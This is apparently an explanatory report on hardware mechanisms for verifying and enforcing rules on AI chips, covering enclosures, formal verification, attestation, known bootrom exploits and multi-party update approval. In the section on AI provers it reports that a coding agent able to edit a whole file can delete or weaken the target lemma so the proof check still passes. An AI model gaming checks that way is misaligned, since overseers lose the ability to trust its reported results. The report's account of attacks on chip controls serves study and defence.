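A physically unclonable function (PUF) offers some protection without a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in a component, so the device does not have to store the key permanently. If that component is the mesh in the enclosure wall, breaking in changes the mesh's measured properties, and the device can no longer recreate the key. Without the key, an attacker can't sign attestation reports in the device's name.

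Petrie and Aarne describe weaknesses in this approach. Measuring the mesh may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. The key also passes through ordinary wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and an attacker with the right equipment might read it there. A PUF could disable a stolen chip by making its encrypted firmware unreadable, but a single leaked copy of that firmware could unlock every chip of the same type.

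The best-tested enclosures protect cryptographic processors, such as those that store keys. FIPS 140, a US government standard, rates such devices from level 1 to level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers reveal little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

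An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, and any opening for air or coolant is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, or using a sealed liquid loop that transfers its heat at the enclosure wall.

A large enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one for each chip. But a single breach would expose many chips, and technicians could not replace a failed chip without breaking the seal. Designers could include spare chips to keep the rack working after a few failures.

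Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware for as long as it is in use. Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check a data centre's equipment thoroughly at the start, then monitor the entrances and return at random. Each chip could also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so an operator would have little time to modify it unnoticed. A missing answer would not prove tampering, because AI chips often break down.

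### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The radiation from a container can show whether it holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, devices that take the measurement, compare it with agreed criteria and display only whether the container passed. The host country worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device to pass everything.

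The UK and Norway developed an information barrier that tested for weapons-grade plutonium and showed the result with a green or red light. Researchers at Princeton University built another around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Its designers could not have anticipated its use in warhead inspections, so they are very unlikely to have hidden a trojan in it for that purpose. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, which makes it simple enough for people to photograph and map completely.

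Even so, Cankaya reports that in three decades, researchers have failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Checking a FlexHEG guarantee processor would be a far larger task than checking the 6502 microprocessor. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of its computing power might need about 1.1 billion, or 300,000 times as many as the 6502. A processor that only stored hashes for later audits could be much smaller.

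The history of cooperation is more encouraging. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, according to Harack and colleagues. The 1987 INF Treaty depended on a device that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet plant complied with the treaty, and work on the device began years before the two sides signed.

### Hardware that is easier to check

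One way to avoid the limits of imaging is to make the verification hardware with an older manufacturing process. Harack and colleagues note that people can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. Such chips would be slower, but the AI chips could still use the latest process if the guarantee did not depend on trusting them.

This works best for controls that handle little data. A cap of 1 megabit per second needs only modest electronics, whereas an interlock on NVLink has to process 900 gigabytes per second. Even a network tap on an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, as Cankaya points out.

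Another option is an FPGA, a chip with a regular grid of logic blocks that its user configures after manufacture. The repeating structure should make physical changes easier to spot. Many trojans are also impractical because the foundry doesn't know which blocks will perform a sensitive task, and the user can switch between equivalent configurations. Manufacturers already sell FPGAs with specially protected supply chains, and air-defence networks use them.

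However, an FPGA provides a correctness guarantee rather than a design guarantee, because its function depends on a configuration file. The verifier has to know that the file is correct and that the chip has loaded it. The verifier gains more confidence in the silicon but has to trust another piece of code, unless the device permanently locks the configuration.

A hardware design is easier to check if it is published. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing the whole flexHEG mechanism so that anyone can audit it. Harack and colleagues suggest offering large rewards to people who find flaws. But publishing a design doesn't show that the foundry followed it, so Petrie and Aarne would compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing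 their outputs.

Rival states could instead supervise production together. Scher and Thiergart propose continuous monitoring of foundries, mutual evaluation of chip designs and tests of the finished chips. This could catch changes that no microscope would find later, such as altered dopants, if the inspectors understood the process well enough to recognise them. But the inspectors would see the same trade secrets that prevent an audit of the design. A foundry with an older process has fewer secrets to protect, so joint supervision is more plausible for a small guarantee processor than for the AI chip.

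Joint supervision would also come too late for chips already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the unsolved problems of on-chip verification and warns that states may have to replace insecure AI chips. Under Cankaya's approach, states would keep the existing chips, and each side would use its own processors to check the other's instead of trying to build processors that both sides trust.

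## How can a verifier check that the software is correct?

A verifier who is allowed to read a control's source code must still check that the code meets its specification, that the chip is running only that code, and that the hardware executes it correctly.

A verifier is unlikely to find every mistake just by reading the code carefully. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a guarantee processor with 10,000 lines of firmware might contain 10 to 30 bugs, and an attacker may need only one of them.

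Testing finds some bugs that reviewers miss, but only for the inputs that someone tries. In *Week 13* of their course notes on chip design, Janapa Reddi and Tschand estimate that even a simple 32-bit processor with a small cache has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. A tester who had checked a billion states per second since the universe began would have covered about 2⁸⁸ of them.

### Proving that code meets its specification

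In formal verification, engineers write the specification in a mathematical language and then prove that the code never does anything the specification forbids, whatever the input. A small program called a proof kernel checks each step of the proof. The verifier can run this check on its own computer, so it doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A state could therefore check a proof written by a rival.

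The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) that isolates programs that share a processor. A guarantee processor could use such a kernel to separate the code that checks workloads from the code that handles network messages. According to Heiser, the first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new tools.

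The proof shows that the C code implements seL4's specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that the simplest version of the specification is about 3,000 lines, less than a third as long as the code, so reviewers have less to read. Further proofs show that the specification keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. A separate tool checks that the compiled program behaves like the C code, so verifiers don't have to trust the compiler.

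Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a control with a specification three times as long would take about nine times as much work. This is a strong reason to keep the rules on a guarantee processor simple.

There is good evidence that such proofs prevent real bugs. The seL4 website quotes researchers who used randomly generated programs to look for errors in compilers. By 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a formally verified compiler. Its development version was the only compiler they tested for which they couldn't find any wrongly compiled code.

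For a very small device, a single proof can cover both the hardware and the software. In 2022, Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT verified three simple hardware security modules this way. These modules are devices that guard secret keys, and one of them, a one-time password generator, had about 3,000 lines of hardware description code. The proofs also ruled out leaks through timing.

### Nvidia's verified firmware

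Nvidia already uses formal methods for some of the code that on-chip controls would depend on. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that the company writes its permanent start-up code in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. Nvidia also uses SPARK for the separation kernel that divides the work of its small control processors into isolated compartments.

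In SPARK, a programmer gives each function a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. Software then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the contract covers. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, says that Nvidia proves selected modules free of run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-range memory access. This rules out the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit, but a licence check that accepted every licence could also be proved free of run-time errors. For root-of-trust code, AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* describes a stronger result, a proof that the code conforms to its specification.

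Nvidia can also mix SPARK with code in C or assembly language. SPARK proves that each call to the other code meets the conditions for making it, but engineers have to test whether that code returns what it should. AdaCore's *NVIDIA using RecordFlux and SPARK to implement SPDM for secure computing* describes a similar approach to attestation, used in a library for the standard messages that devices use to report their firmware. Code that reads messages from outsiders is an obvious target for attack, so it is a sensible candidate for proof.

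### A proof that covers every program

Formal verification can also support a design guarantee. Morello, an experimental processor from Arm, replaces ordinary memory addresses with "capabilities", which combine an address with limits on what a program may do there. A hidden tag marks each genuine capability. Software can tighten a capability's limits but can't loosen them or forge a new capability.

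Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Arm proved that Morello's instruction set enforces this rule for any code, except at defined transfers of control to another part of the system. In the notation of the first section, they proved P(H, s) for all s, where H is the instruction set rather than a physical chip.

Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes how much work the proof took. Arm's specification had 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 in the proof software. Two people spent about 24 person-months on the main proof, after 23 person-months of preparation. They wrote about 17,500 lines for the proof and its tools, and software generated another 37,000. A laptop processor can check the whole proof in less than eight hours of computing time, so a verifier could easily repeat the check.

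The work revealed three flaws that would have broken the rule, and Arm fixed them before manufacture. Such flaws might have been impossible to repair in a finished chip. But the proof covers the design of the instruction set, not the circuits that implement it. The researchers considered a proof of the full hardware beyond the state of the art. They also assumed that nobody had attached an external debugger, which can bypass the protections.

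### What a proof leaves out

Code can meet its specification and still fail to do what its users want. Suppose the specification for a firmware licence requires the chip to stop without a valid licence, but doesn't require each licence to work only once. Firmware verified against that specification could accept the same licence every week. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal. Engineers can only write down particular properties and prove those.

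Proofs also rely on code that they don't cover. In the original seL4 project, this included 1,200 lines of start-up code and 600 lines of assembly language. In 2026, Heiser still assumed that both were correct, and noted that the proof applies only to a single processor core. The unverified start-up code is a problem for on-chip controls because many of their security checks happen at start-up.

The software around a proof checker can also contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes testing a data-compression program verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Fuzzing the program, which means running it on many automatically generated inputs, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. The proof was sound, but it didn't cover the runtime.

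Proofs about software also commonly assume that the processor running it behaves as modeled. In 2021, two security researchers set out to attack Nvidia's SPARK firmware and instead found a vulnerability in RISC-V, the instruction set of the processor it ran on, according to AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021). Physical interference, such as radiation or running a chip too fast, can also make a processor behave differently from the model.

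Most proofs of this kind also ignore time. Suppose a guarantee processor takes slightly longer to sign a certificate when a particular bit of its secret key is 1. Every signature would be correct, but someone who timed enough of them might work out the key and forge certificates. The seL4 and Morello proofs can't rule this out, because their processor models leave out timing. An abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026 describes work on proofs of "time protection" for seL4 as still under way.

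### AI and the cost of proof

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Results from 2026 support this forecast for writing proofs, the most laborious part of verification. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a mathematical framework for verifying programs that run several tasks at once, and asked Claude Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent, to write new ones. It proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in about 380 hours without expert help, 79 per cent of them on the first attempt. Earlier AI systems typically proved 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted, mostly in easier areas.

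The agent worked without internet access, and apart from trivial cases its proofs differed from the human ones. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although people had proved similar lemmas in another language. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But human experts had already decided which lemmas to prove and how to state them. For new firmware, a person or a program would have to choose and state the lemmas first.

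Kan and colleagues also found that when an agent can edit the whole file, it can delete the target lemma or replace it with a weaker one, and the file will still pass the proof check. Their system therefore checks that every original statement is present and unchanged. A verifier who receives a proof from a rival needs to make the same check.

Proving a large project correct with AI is still expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts about 70,000 separate proof goals in seL4, or 140,000 including earlier versions. At $12.60 per goal, the average for one existing agent, AI fees would total $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The original proof took 11 person-years, which would cost $2.2 million if an expert costs $200,000 a year, so the saving from using AI would be modest.

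Prices are falling, however. Xu and colleagues built an agent that cost between 2.3 and 4.7 times less than one from Amazon on problems that both solved. Their agent proved 89 per cent of the goals in a benchmark drawn from program verification. A project that used it would still need another way to prove the rest, because one unproved goal can hide the flaw an attacker needs.

AI provers are now also used on production security code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a process that translates production cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems complete the proofs. The same approach could verify the code that checks signatures in an on-chip control. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that if AI can write a program and prove it correct in one pass, verification will speed up development instead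 of slowing it down.

Some researchers let AI write the specifications too. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that AI agents wrote specifications and more than 1,200 checked theorems for three existing software projects, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. This approach helps find mistakes, but it provides weaker evidence that none remain. Janapa Reddi and Tschand warn that if similar AI models write both a design and the properties to check, the two may share a misunderstanding. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that although AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce, it hasn't by itself made them easier to trust.

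Attackers can also use AI to find bugs. At the seL4 Summit, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation said that AI code analysis was an annoyance in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. A chip maker can use the same tools before release, but better ones will appear during the chip's lifetime, and code in read-only memory can't be patched. Unverified firmware therefore becomes a riskier basis for a control as bugs get easier to find. Verified code is less exposed, because any remaining flaws must be in the specification or the assumptions.

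Regulators are beginning to recognise formal verification. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation reported at the same summit that a draft EU standard for operating systems had accepted it as a way to reduce security risks. But neither a standard nor an easier proof can show that two governments understand a rule the same way, or that a particular chip is running the verified code.

### From source code to running code

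People review source code, but a chip runs the binary file that a compiler makes from it. To check that the two match, the verifier can compile the source and compare the result with the manufacturer's file. The files usually differ even when everyone is honest, because compilers may record the time, the folder names or their own version number. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The verifier can then calculate the file's hash and check that it appears in the chip's attestation report.

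The compiler could be compromised. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's. If both sides used the same compromised compiler, their files would match and both would contain the backdoor. Checking the binary against the source, as the seL4 researchers do, avoids this problem.

The chip also has to record what it loads. Secure boot rejects unapproved programs, whereas measured start-up keeps a record of every program, approved or not. Before starting the next program, each stage calculates its hash h and updates a running record M:

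M ← hash(M, h).

Later programs can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so a modified program can't erase the evidence that it was loaded. Restarting the chip clears the record, but measurement then starts again. The method depends on the first code that runs being trustworthy, because no earlier code has measured it. If that first code is malicious, it can record the hash of an approved program and start a different one.

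### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia's confidential computing shows how these pieces fit together. It is meant to let customers run programs on someone else's server without the server's operator being able to read or alter them. The customer's software runs in a protected area of the server's main processor and exchanges encrypted data with the AI chip. The customer is the verifier here, but a regulator could follow the same steps:

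1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives the chip a secret identity key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, its security processor checks the firmware and records its measurements.
3. The customer's software asks for a report and supplies a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia.
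5. The software sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
6. The service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a list of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.
7. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the customer decides whether to send the chip any confidential data.

NVIDIA describes the last part of this chain in its account of Fleet Intelligence, which uses the same attestation technology. The final answer is a single word, but it depends on several parties:

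| Party | What the verifier trusts it to do |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and its foundry, as manufacturers | Keep no copy of the secret key and certify only genuine chips |
| Nvidia, as author of the firmware | Write start-up code that measures honestly and doesn't leak the key |
| Maker of the main processor, such as AMD or Intel | Protect the software that requests and forwards the report |
| Nvidia, as publisher of the manifest | List only the hashes of firmware it stands behind |
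| Nvidia, as operator of the attestation service | Compare the values correctly and report the true result |
| Operator of the data centre | Refrain from sophisticated physical attacks, which Nvidia doesn't claim to prevent |

A verifier with the source code could rely less on Nvidia. It could compute the expected values from a reproducible build instead of taking them from Nvidia's manifest, and check the signature itself instead of using Nvidia's service. But it would still depend on Nvidia for the identity key, and on the main processor's manufacturer for a similar key.

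Passing the check, like having a valid signature, is no evidence that the firmware is correct. The measurements also cover only the code as the chip loaded it, so an attacker who later exploits a buffer overflow to take control of the running program may leave them unchanged.

Approved firmware can still run a forbidden workload, so the verifier also needs evidence about the workload. Petrie and Aarne describe a method from the company EQTY Lab that extends the chain of signatures to the workload. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software first loaded, along with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data loaded for training. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

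Harack and colleagues suggest that two states could use confidential computing to review each other's code. Both sides would inspect a program before it entered the protected environment, and attestation would then confirm that the same program was running. Each side could still hide its data and some of its code. But they warn that a capable state might find flaws in the confidential-computing system itself, and researchers have already broken several secure processors.

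### Faithful execution

The last condition is that the processor executes the code correctly. A manufacturing defect, a hardware trojan or a well-timed disturbance to the power supply could make a correct program give the wrong answer.

Some defences can be part of the program. Firmware can repeat an important step, such as a signature check, and stop if the results differ. An attacker then has to disturb the chip successfully at several moments instead of one.

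In lockstep processing, two or more processors run the same instructions and their results are compared. With two processors, a mismatch reveals an error but not which processor made it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three guarantee processors could take a majority vote. If an attack made each one fail independently one time in 1,000, at least two would fail together about three times in a million. The failures may not be independent, though, because one disturbance to a shared power supply could affect all three.

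Buying the processors from different manufacturers makes a shared trojan less likely, but it also gives more manufacturers a chance to plant a trojan. If two processors had to agree before the AI chip could run, either manufacturer could shut the chip down. With a majority vote of three, a single compromised processor could neither shut the chip down nor approve a forbidden workload. But the circuit that counts the votes has to work correctly, and voting doesn't protect against a bug in the program, since every processor runs the same code.

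Duplicating a whole AI chip in this way would at least double the cost. Random recomputation, already described for checking logs, is cheaper, but a guarantee processor that rechecks one operation in 192 will miss a single false result more than 99 per cent of the time. Random recomputation can therefore reveal a large hidden training run. It can't protect a signature check, where one wrong answer can defeat the control, so lockstep is better suited to that job.

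For matrix multiplication, which makes up most AI work, there is a faster test than repeating the calculation. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B by choosing a random list of zeros and ones, x, and testing whether

A(Bx) = Cx.

If C is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time, and each repetition with a new x halves the chance of missing it. Multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers, while one test takes about 300 million, or 0.03 per cent as many. A guarantee processor could therefore check far more of the work than it could repeat, if it could read the matrices fast enough.

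Rounding complicates both recomputation and this test. AI chips store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The verifier must either tolerate small differences, which leaves a cheater some room to alter results, or require every chip to add numbers in a fixed order, which may slow the work.

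## What happens when each kind of guarantee fails?

Some flaws will survive all of these checks. The damage from each depends on how many devices share it and who, if anyone, can repair it. Unlike owners of most products, the owner of a chip with an unwelcome control may prefer to keep the flaw, so a repair that needs the owner's cooperation may never happen.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia tried to deter cryptocurrency miners from buying a new graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060, by making it run at half speed when it detected Ethereum mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of the limiter as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. The limiter was a correctness guarantee because only code kept the chip from mining at full speed.

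The limiter lasted less than a month. In March, Nvidia released a test version of its driver that lacked part of the limiting code, which let some cards mine at full speed. The cards checked that each driver had a valid Nvidia signature, and this one did, as Smith explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. But people had already copied it and could keep using it indefinitely because it had no expiry date.

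The damage was partial. The driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some of Nvidia's other checks still worked, including one on how the card was connected to the computer.

Nvidia's repair reached only cards shipped from mid-May, which required a newer driver with an updated limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, suggests that Nvidia probably blew a fuse or two in these cards so that they would accept only newer start-up firmware, which would reject older drivers. Cards already in use went on accepting the faulty driver. Rollback protection would not have solved this problem, because it blocks old versions only after the owner has installed a newer one.

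Nvidia later seems to have removed the limiter on purpose. TechPowerUp reported that a card owner had found no limiter in driver 522.25, although the release notes did not mention the change. It described the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock. A regulator who relies on a manufacturer's signature is therefore exposed to the manufacturer's mistakes and to changes in its commercial interests.

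### Flaws in read-only code

In April 2018, the hardware researcher Katherine Temkin described a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra processors that let people run unapproved firmware on the Nintendo Switch games console. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) quotes Temkin calling the flaw a "coding mistake". All of the about 15 million consoles Nintendo had shipped by then had the flaw, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) reported that Nintendo could correct the code in new consoles at the factory, but that no update could correct it in consoles already sold.

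Researchers still find flaws like this. In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported one to Qualcomm that affects at least seven chip series. Qualcomm acknowledged it the following month, but firmware updates do not fix it, according to OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability*. In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift published a flaw in two generations of Apple chips, the A12 and A13. The best remedy is to buy newer hardware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*.

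Using the Apple flaw requires physical possession of the device. That greatly reduces the risk to an ordinary phone owner, but it would hardly protect an on-chip control, because an operator who wants to defeat the control already has the chips. The Apple attack takes less than two seconds per device, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). At that speed, an operator could unlock 10,000 chips in under six hours, plus the time needed to reach and connect each one.

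Keys that nobody can change cause a similar problem. *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a line of Siemens industrial controllers whose security chips all contain the same secret material. Someone with one controller's security chip could use it to produce altered firmware that the others would accept. MITRE warns that owners may have to replace devices with such flaws. Giving each chip its own key, as Nvidia does with the H100's identity key, limits the damage if one key is stolen.

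### Physical attacks on protected modes

Many processors have a protected mode that keeps sensitive code and data separate from everything else on the device. Confidential computing depends on these modes, but manufacturers and would-be regulators disagree about which attacks the modes should withstand.

In late 2025, researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, showed that someone with physical access to a MediaTek phone chip could take control of its most privileged mode. The flaw is in read-only code, so MediaTek cannot patch it. Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time, according to Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300*. An attacker would so need between two and 17 minutes on average. MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip.

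MediaTek's answer is reasonable for a phone, but a regulator who used the same protected mode to control the phone's owner would be relying on it in the situation that MediaTek had excluded. Flashbots, a research organisation that uses protected modes to process blockchain transactions, judges in *Secure hardware* that the products on the market are not secure enough. It adds that Intel has announced a feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that addresses physical attacks.

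If an attack rarely succeeds, that gives little protection when one check guards the whole chip, because the attacker can keep trying. It gives more protection with the embedded off-switch, which has thousands of separate checks. If each attempt took a second and succeeded 1 per cent of the time, an attacker would need about 100 seconds per block, or 11.6 days for 10,000 blocks. If each success gave a block half a day's allowance, in line with Petrie's assumption of two licences per day, the attacker could keep only about 430 of the 10,000 blocks running at once.

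This estimate fails if the attack corrupts the usage counter and gives a block a huge allowance, or if a single disturbance affects many blocks. Petrie would therefore vary the timing of the checks between blocks and add circuits that reset the counter when they detect a disturbance.

### Ageing cryptography

A control can also fail on a chip that has no mistakes, if someone learns to break its signature scheme. The security of RSA, a widely used scheme, depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of large numbers. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999, when many systems still used keys of that length, and have factored longer ones since. Petrie's main off-switch design uses a different scheme, based on elliptic curves. But in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would break both schemes on a large enough quantum computer. Petrie and Aarne think that advances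 in AI could help people develop such computers sooner.

Anyone who could calculate the regulator's private key from the public key could license every matching chip without touching it, as could anyone who stole the private key.

Petrie's design wires the public key into the off-switch so that nobody can change the key by accident or on purpose, which also prevents the regulator from replacing it. If the key is too short, a longer one may not fit the circuit, and if the algorithm is broken, the whole signature checker is useless. Using different keys for different batches limits the damage from a stolen key, but not from a broken algorithm that all the batches share.

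Firmware can receive a new key and a new algorithm only through an update whose signature the chip has to check. If the first check at start-up uses a fixed key and algorithm, the security of every later replacement depends on them, and the manufacturer can strengthen later checks but not this one. Any repair also has to be installed before an attacker can forge the manufacturer's signature, because after that the chip cannot distinguish the manufacturer's repair from the attacker's update.

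As a precaution, Petrie would use several algorithms from the start, mixing circuit designs on each chip and including some that resist quantum computers. But Petrie noted in 2025 that quantum-resistant signature schemes were still under review, so a manufacturer that hardwired only one of them would risk a flaw being found in it later.

If the authoriser lost every copy of its private key, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, because the off-switch stops chips by default. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. A broken connection to the authoriser would also eventually stop the chips, so each licence should last long enough, perhaps several days, for someone to deliver the next one by another route.

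### Repair and sabotage

The table compares these failures with the physical removal of a bandwidth cap.

| Failure | Devices affected | Possible repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker signs a faulty driver or firmware | Every device that accepts it | A new version, if devices must install it | Whoever signs updates |
| Flaw in read-only code or fixed logic | Every device with the same design | New hardware | The manufacturer, then owners who buy replacements |
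| Theft of a key unique to one chip | One | Stop trusting that key | The verifier |
| Theft of a licensing key wired into chips | Every chip with the matching public key | New hardware | The manufacturer, then owners who buy replacements |
| Broken signature algorithm in updatable code | Every device that uses it | An update, if the start-up check is still secure | Whoever signs updates |
| Operator adds a missing link to a chip | One for each physical modification | Remove the chip or the link | Inspectors with access |

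A correctness guarantee based on updatable code can fail everywhere at once, but its maker may be able to repair it everywhere within days. The maker's power to sign updates also lets it weaken the control, and a government could order it to do so. If the logic is fixed, nobody can weaken or repair the control after manufacture. A missing link largely avoids this dilemma because it has no decision-making circuit that could contain a mistake.

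Between rival states, a flaw that one side finds first could be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a treaty between two powers that restricts AI development. They give the value of staying in the treaty as 1 and the value of winning an unrestricted race as W. Losing the race and a catastrophe that harms both sides each count as 0. If p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the probability that the first side to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe, cheating doesn't pay as long as

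W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With the example values W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above about 74 per cent. If chips only report violations, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps q closer to 50 per cent. If chips enforce the rules, a side that evades the rules gains more because its rival's chips are still locked. Physical tampering would give it this advantage slowly, while a firmware flaw might unlock its whole stock of chips.

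The model somewhat overstates how stable treaties are. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a global catastrophe, so cheating is more tempting than the formula implies. But the comparison between slow and fast failures doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Approval by several parties

FlexHEG would reduce the danger of a malicious or careless update by requiring k of n authorised parties to sign it. The guarantee processor would hash the update, check each signature against a stored list of public keys, count each party once, and install the update if the count reached k. Replacing the whole system could require more signatures than changing a number within an agreed range. An update could change the list of parties or the number of signatures required, so a group that once gathered enough signatures could keep control.

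A higher k makes sabotage harder, but it makes repair harder too. An attacker needs k keys to approve a harmful update, while n − k + 1 parties can block a repair by refusing to sign or losing their keys. Suppose there are five parties. For each one, there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker has its key and, separately, a 5 per cent chance that it can't or won't sign an urgent repair. If the parties are independent of each other, the risks are:

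| Signatures required | Attacker can approve an update | Parties fail to approve a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A majority rule works well here, but states are not independent of each other. Aarne and Petrie warn that under such a rule, some states could collude to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They expect every major power to demand a veto, so their basic scheme requires signatures from all of a small group of approvers. (If states hold different numbers of votes, a state needs n − k + 1 to have a veto. Aarne and Petrie say n − k, but that would leave the others with exactly k.)

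The states would then be choosing the arrangement in which repairs are most likely to fail. A state secretly exploiting a flaw could veto the update that fixed it, although a veto without a good reason might arouse suspicion.

### Making owners install repairs

An approved repair has no effect until the chip's owner installs it. Voluntary updates are enough if flexHEG only reports how a chip is used, because each report includes the version of the rules it covers, but they aren't enough if the device has to enforce new rules.

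Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that specify a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip if its firmware was too old, or if it had run for too long without a new licence. Owners could receive the licences by any route, so the chips would not need an internet connection. A requirement like this could have blocked Nvidia's faulty driver on all RTX 3060 cards, including those already sold, if the driver had no control over the licence check.

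An owner can ignore an urgent repair until their current licence expires. With three-month licences, that could be up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but create more work for operators. For isolated data centres, a one-way link could deliver frequent licences without letting any data out.

Aarne and Petrie describe a variant in which each firmware update has its own expiry date. Early versions might last a month, so that developers could correct mistakes quickly, and later ones might last longer. A device with expired firmware would lock down. But if the approvers could not agree on the next update, all the devices would stop, and any approver could use this threat to extract concessions.

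To prevent this, a majority of approvers, or even a single one, could be allowed to extend the current version. But a state could then cheat by agreeing to stricter rules in public, secretly signing an extension for the old rules, and using it in some of its data centres. Attestation would reveal the old version on any chip the verifier could query, but the state might claim that the chips running it had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

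Forced updates can't fix a flaw that lets an operator bypass the licence check, because the device will no longer enforce the minimum version and will keep running the old firmware. The code that checks licences and installs updates is therefore the most important code to verify formally.

### A permanent baseline

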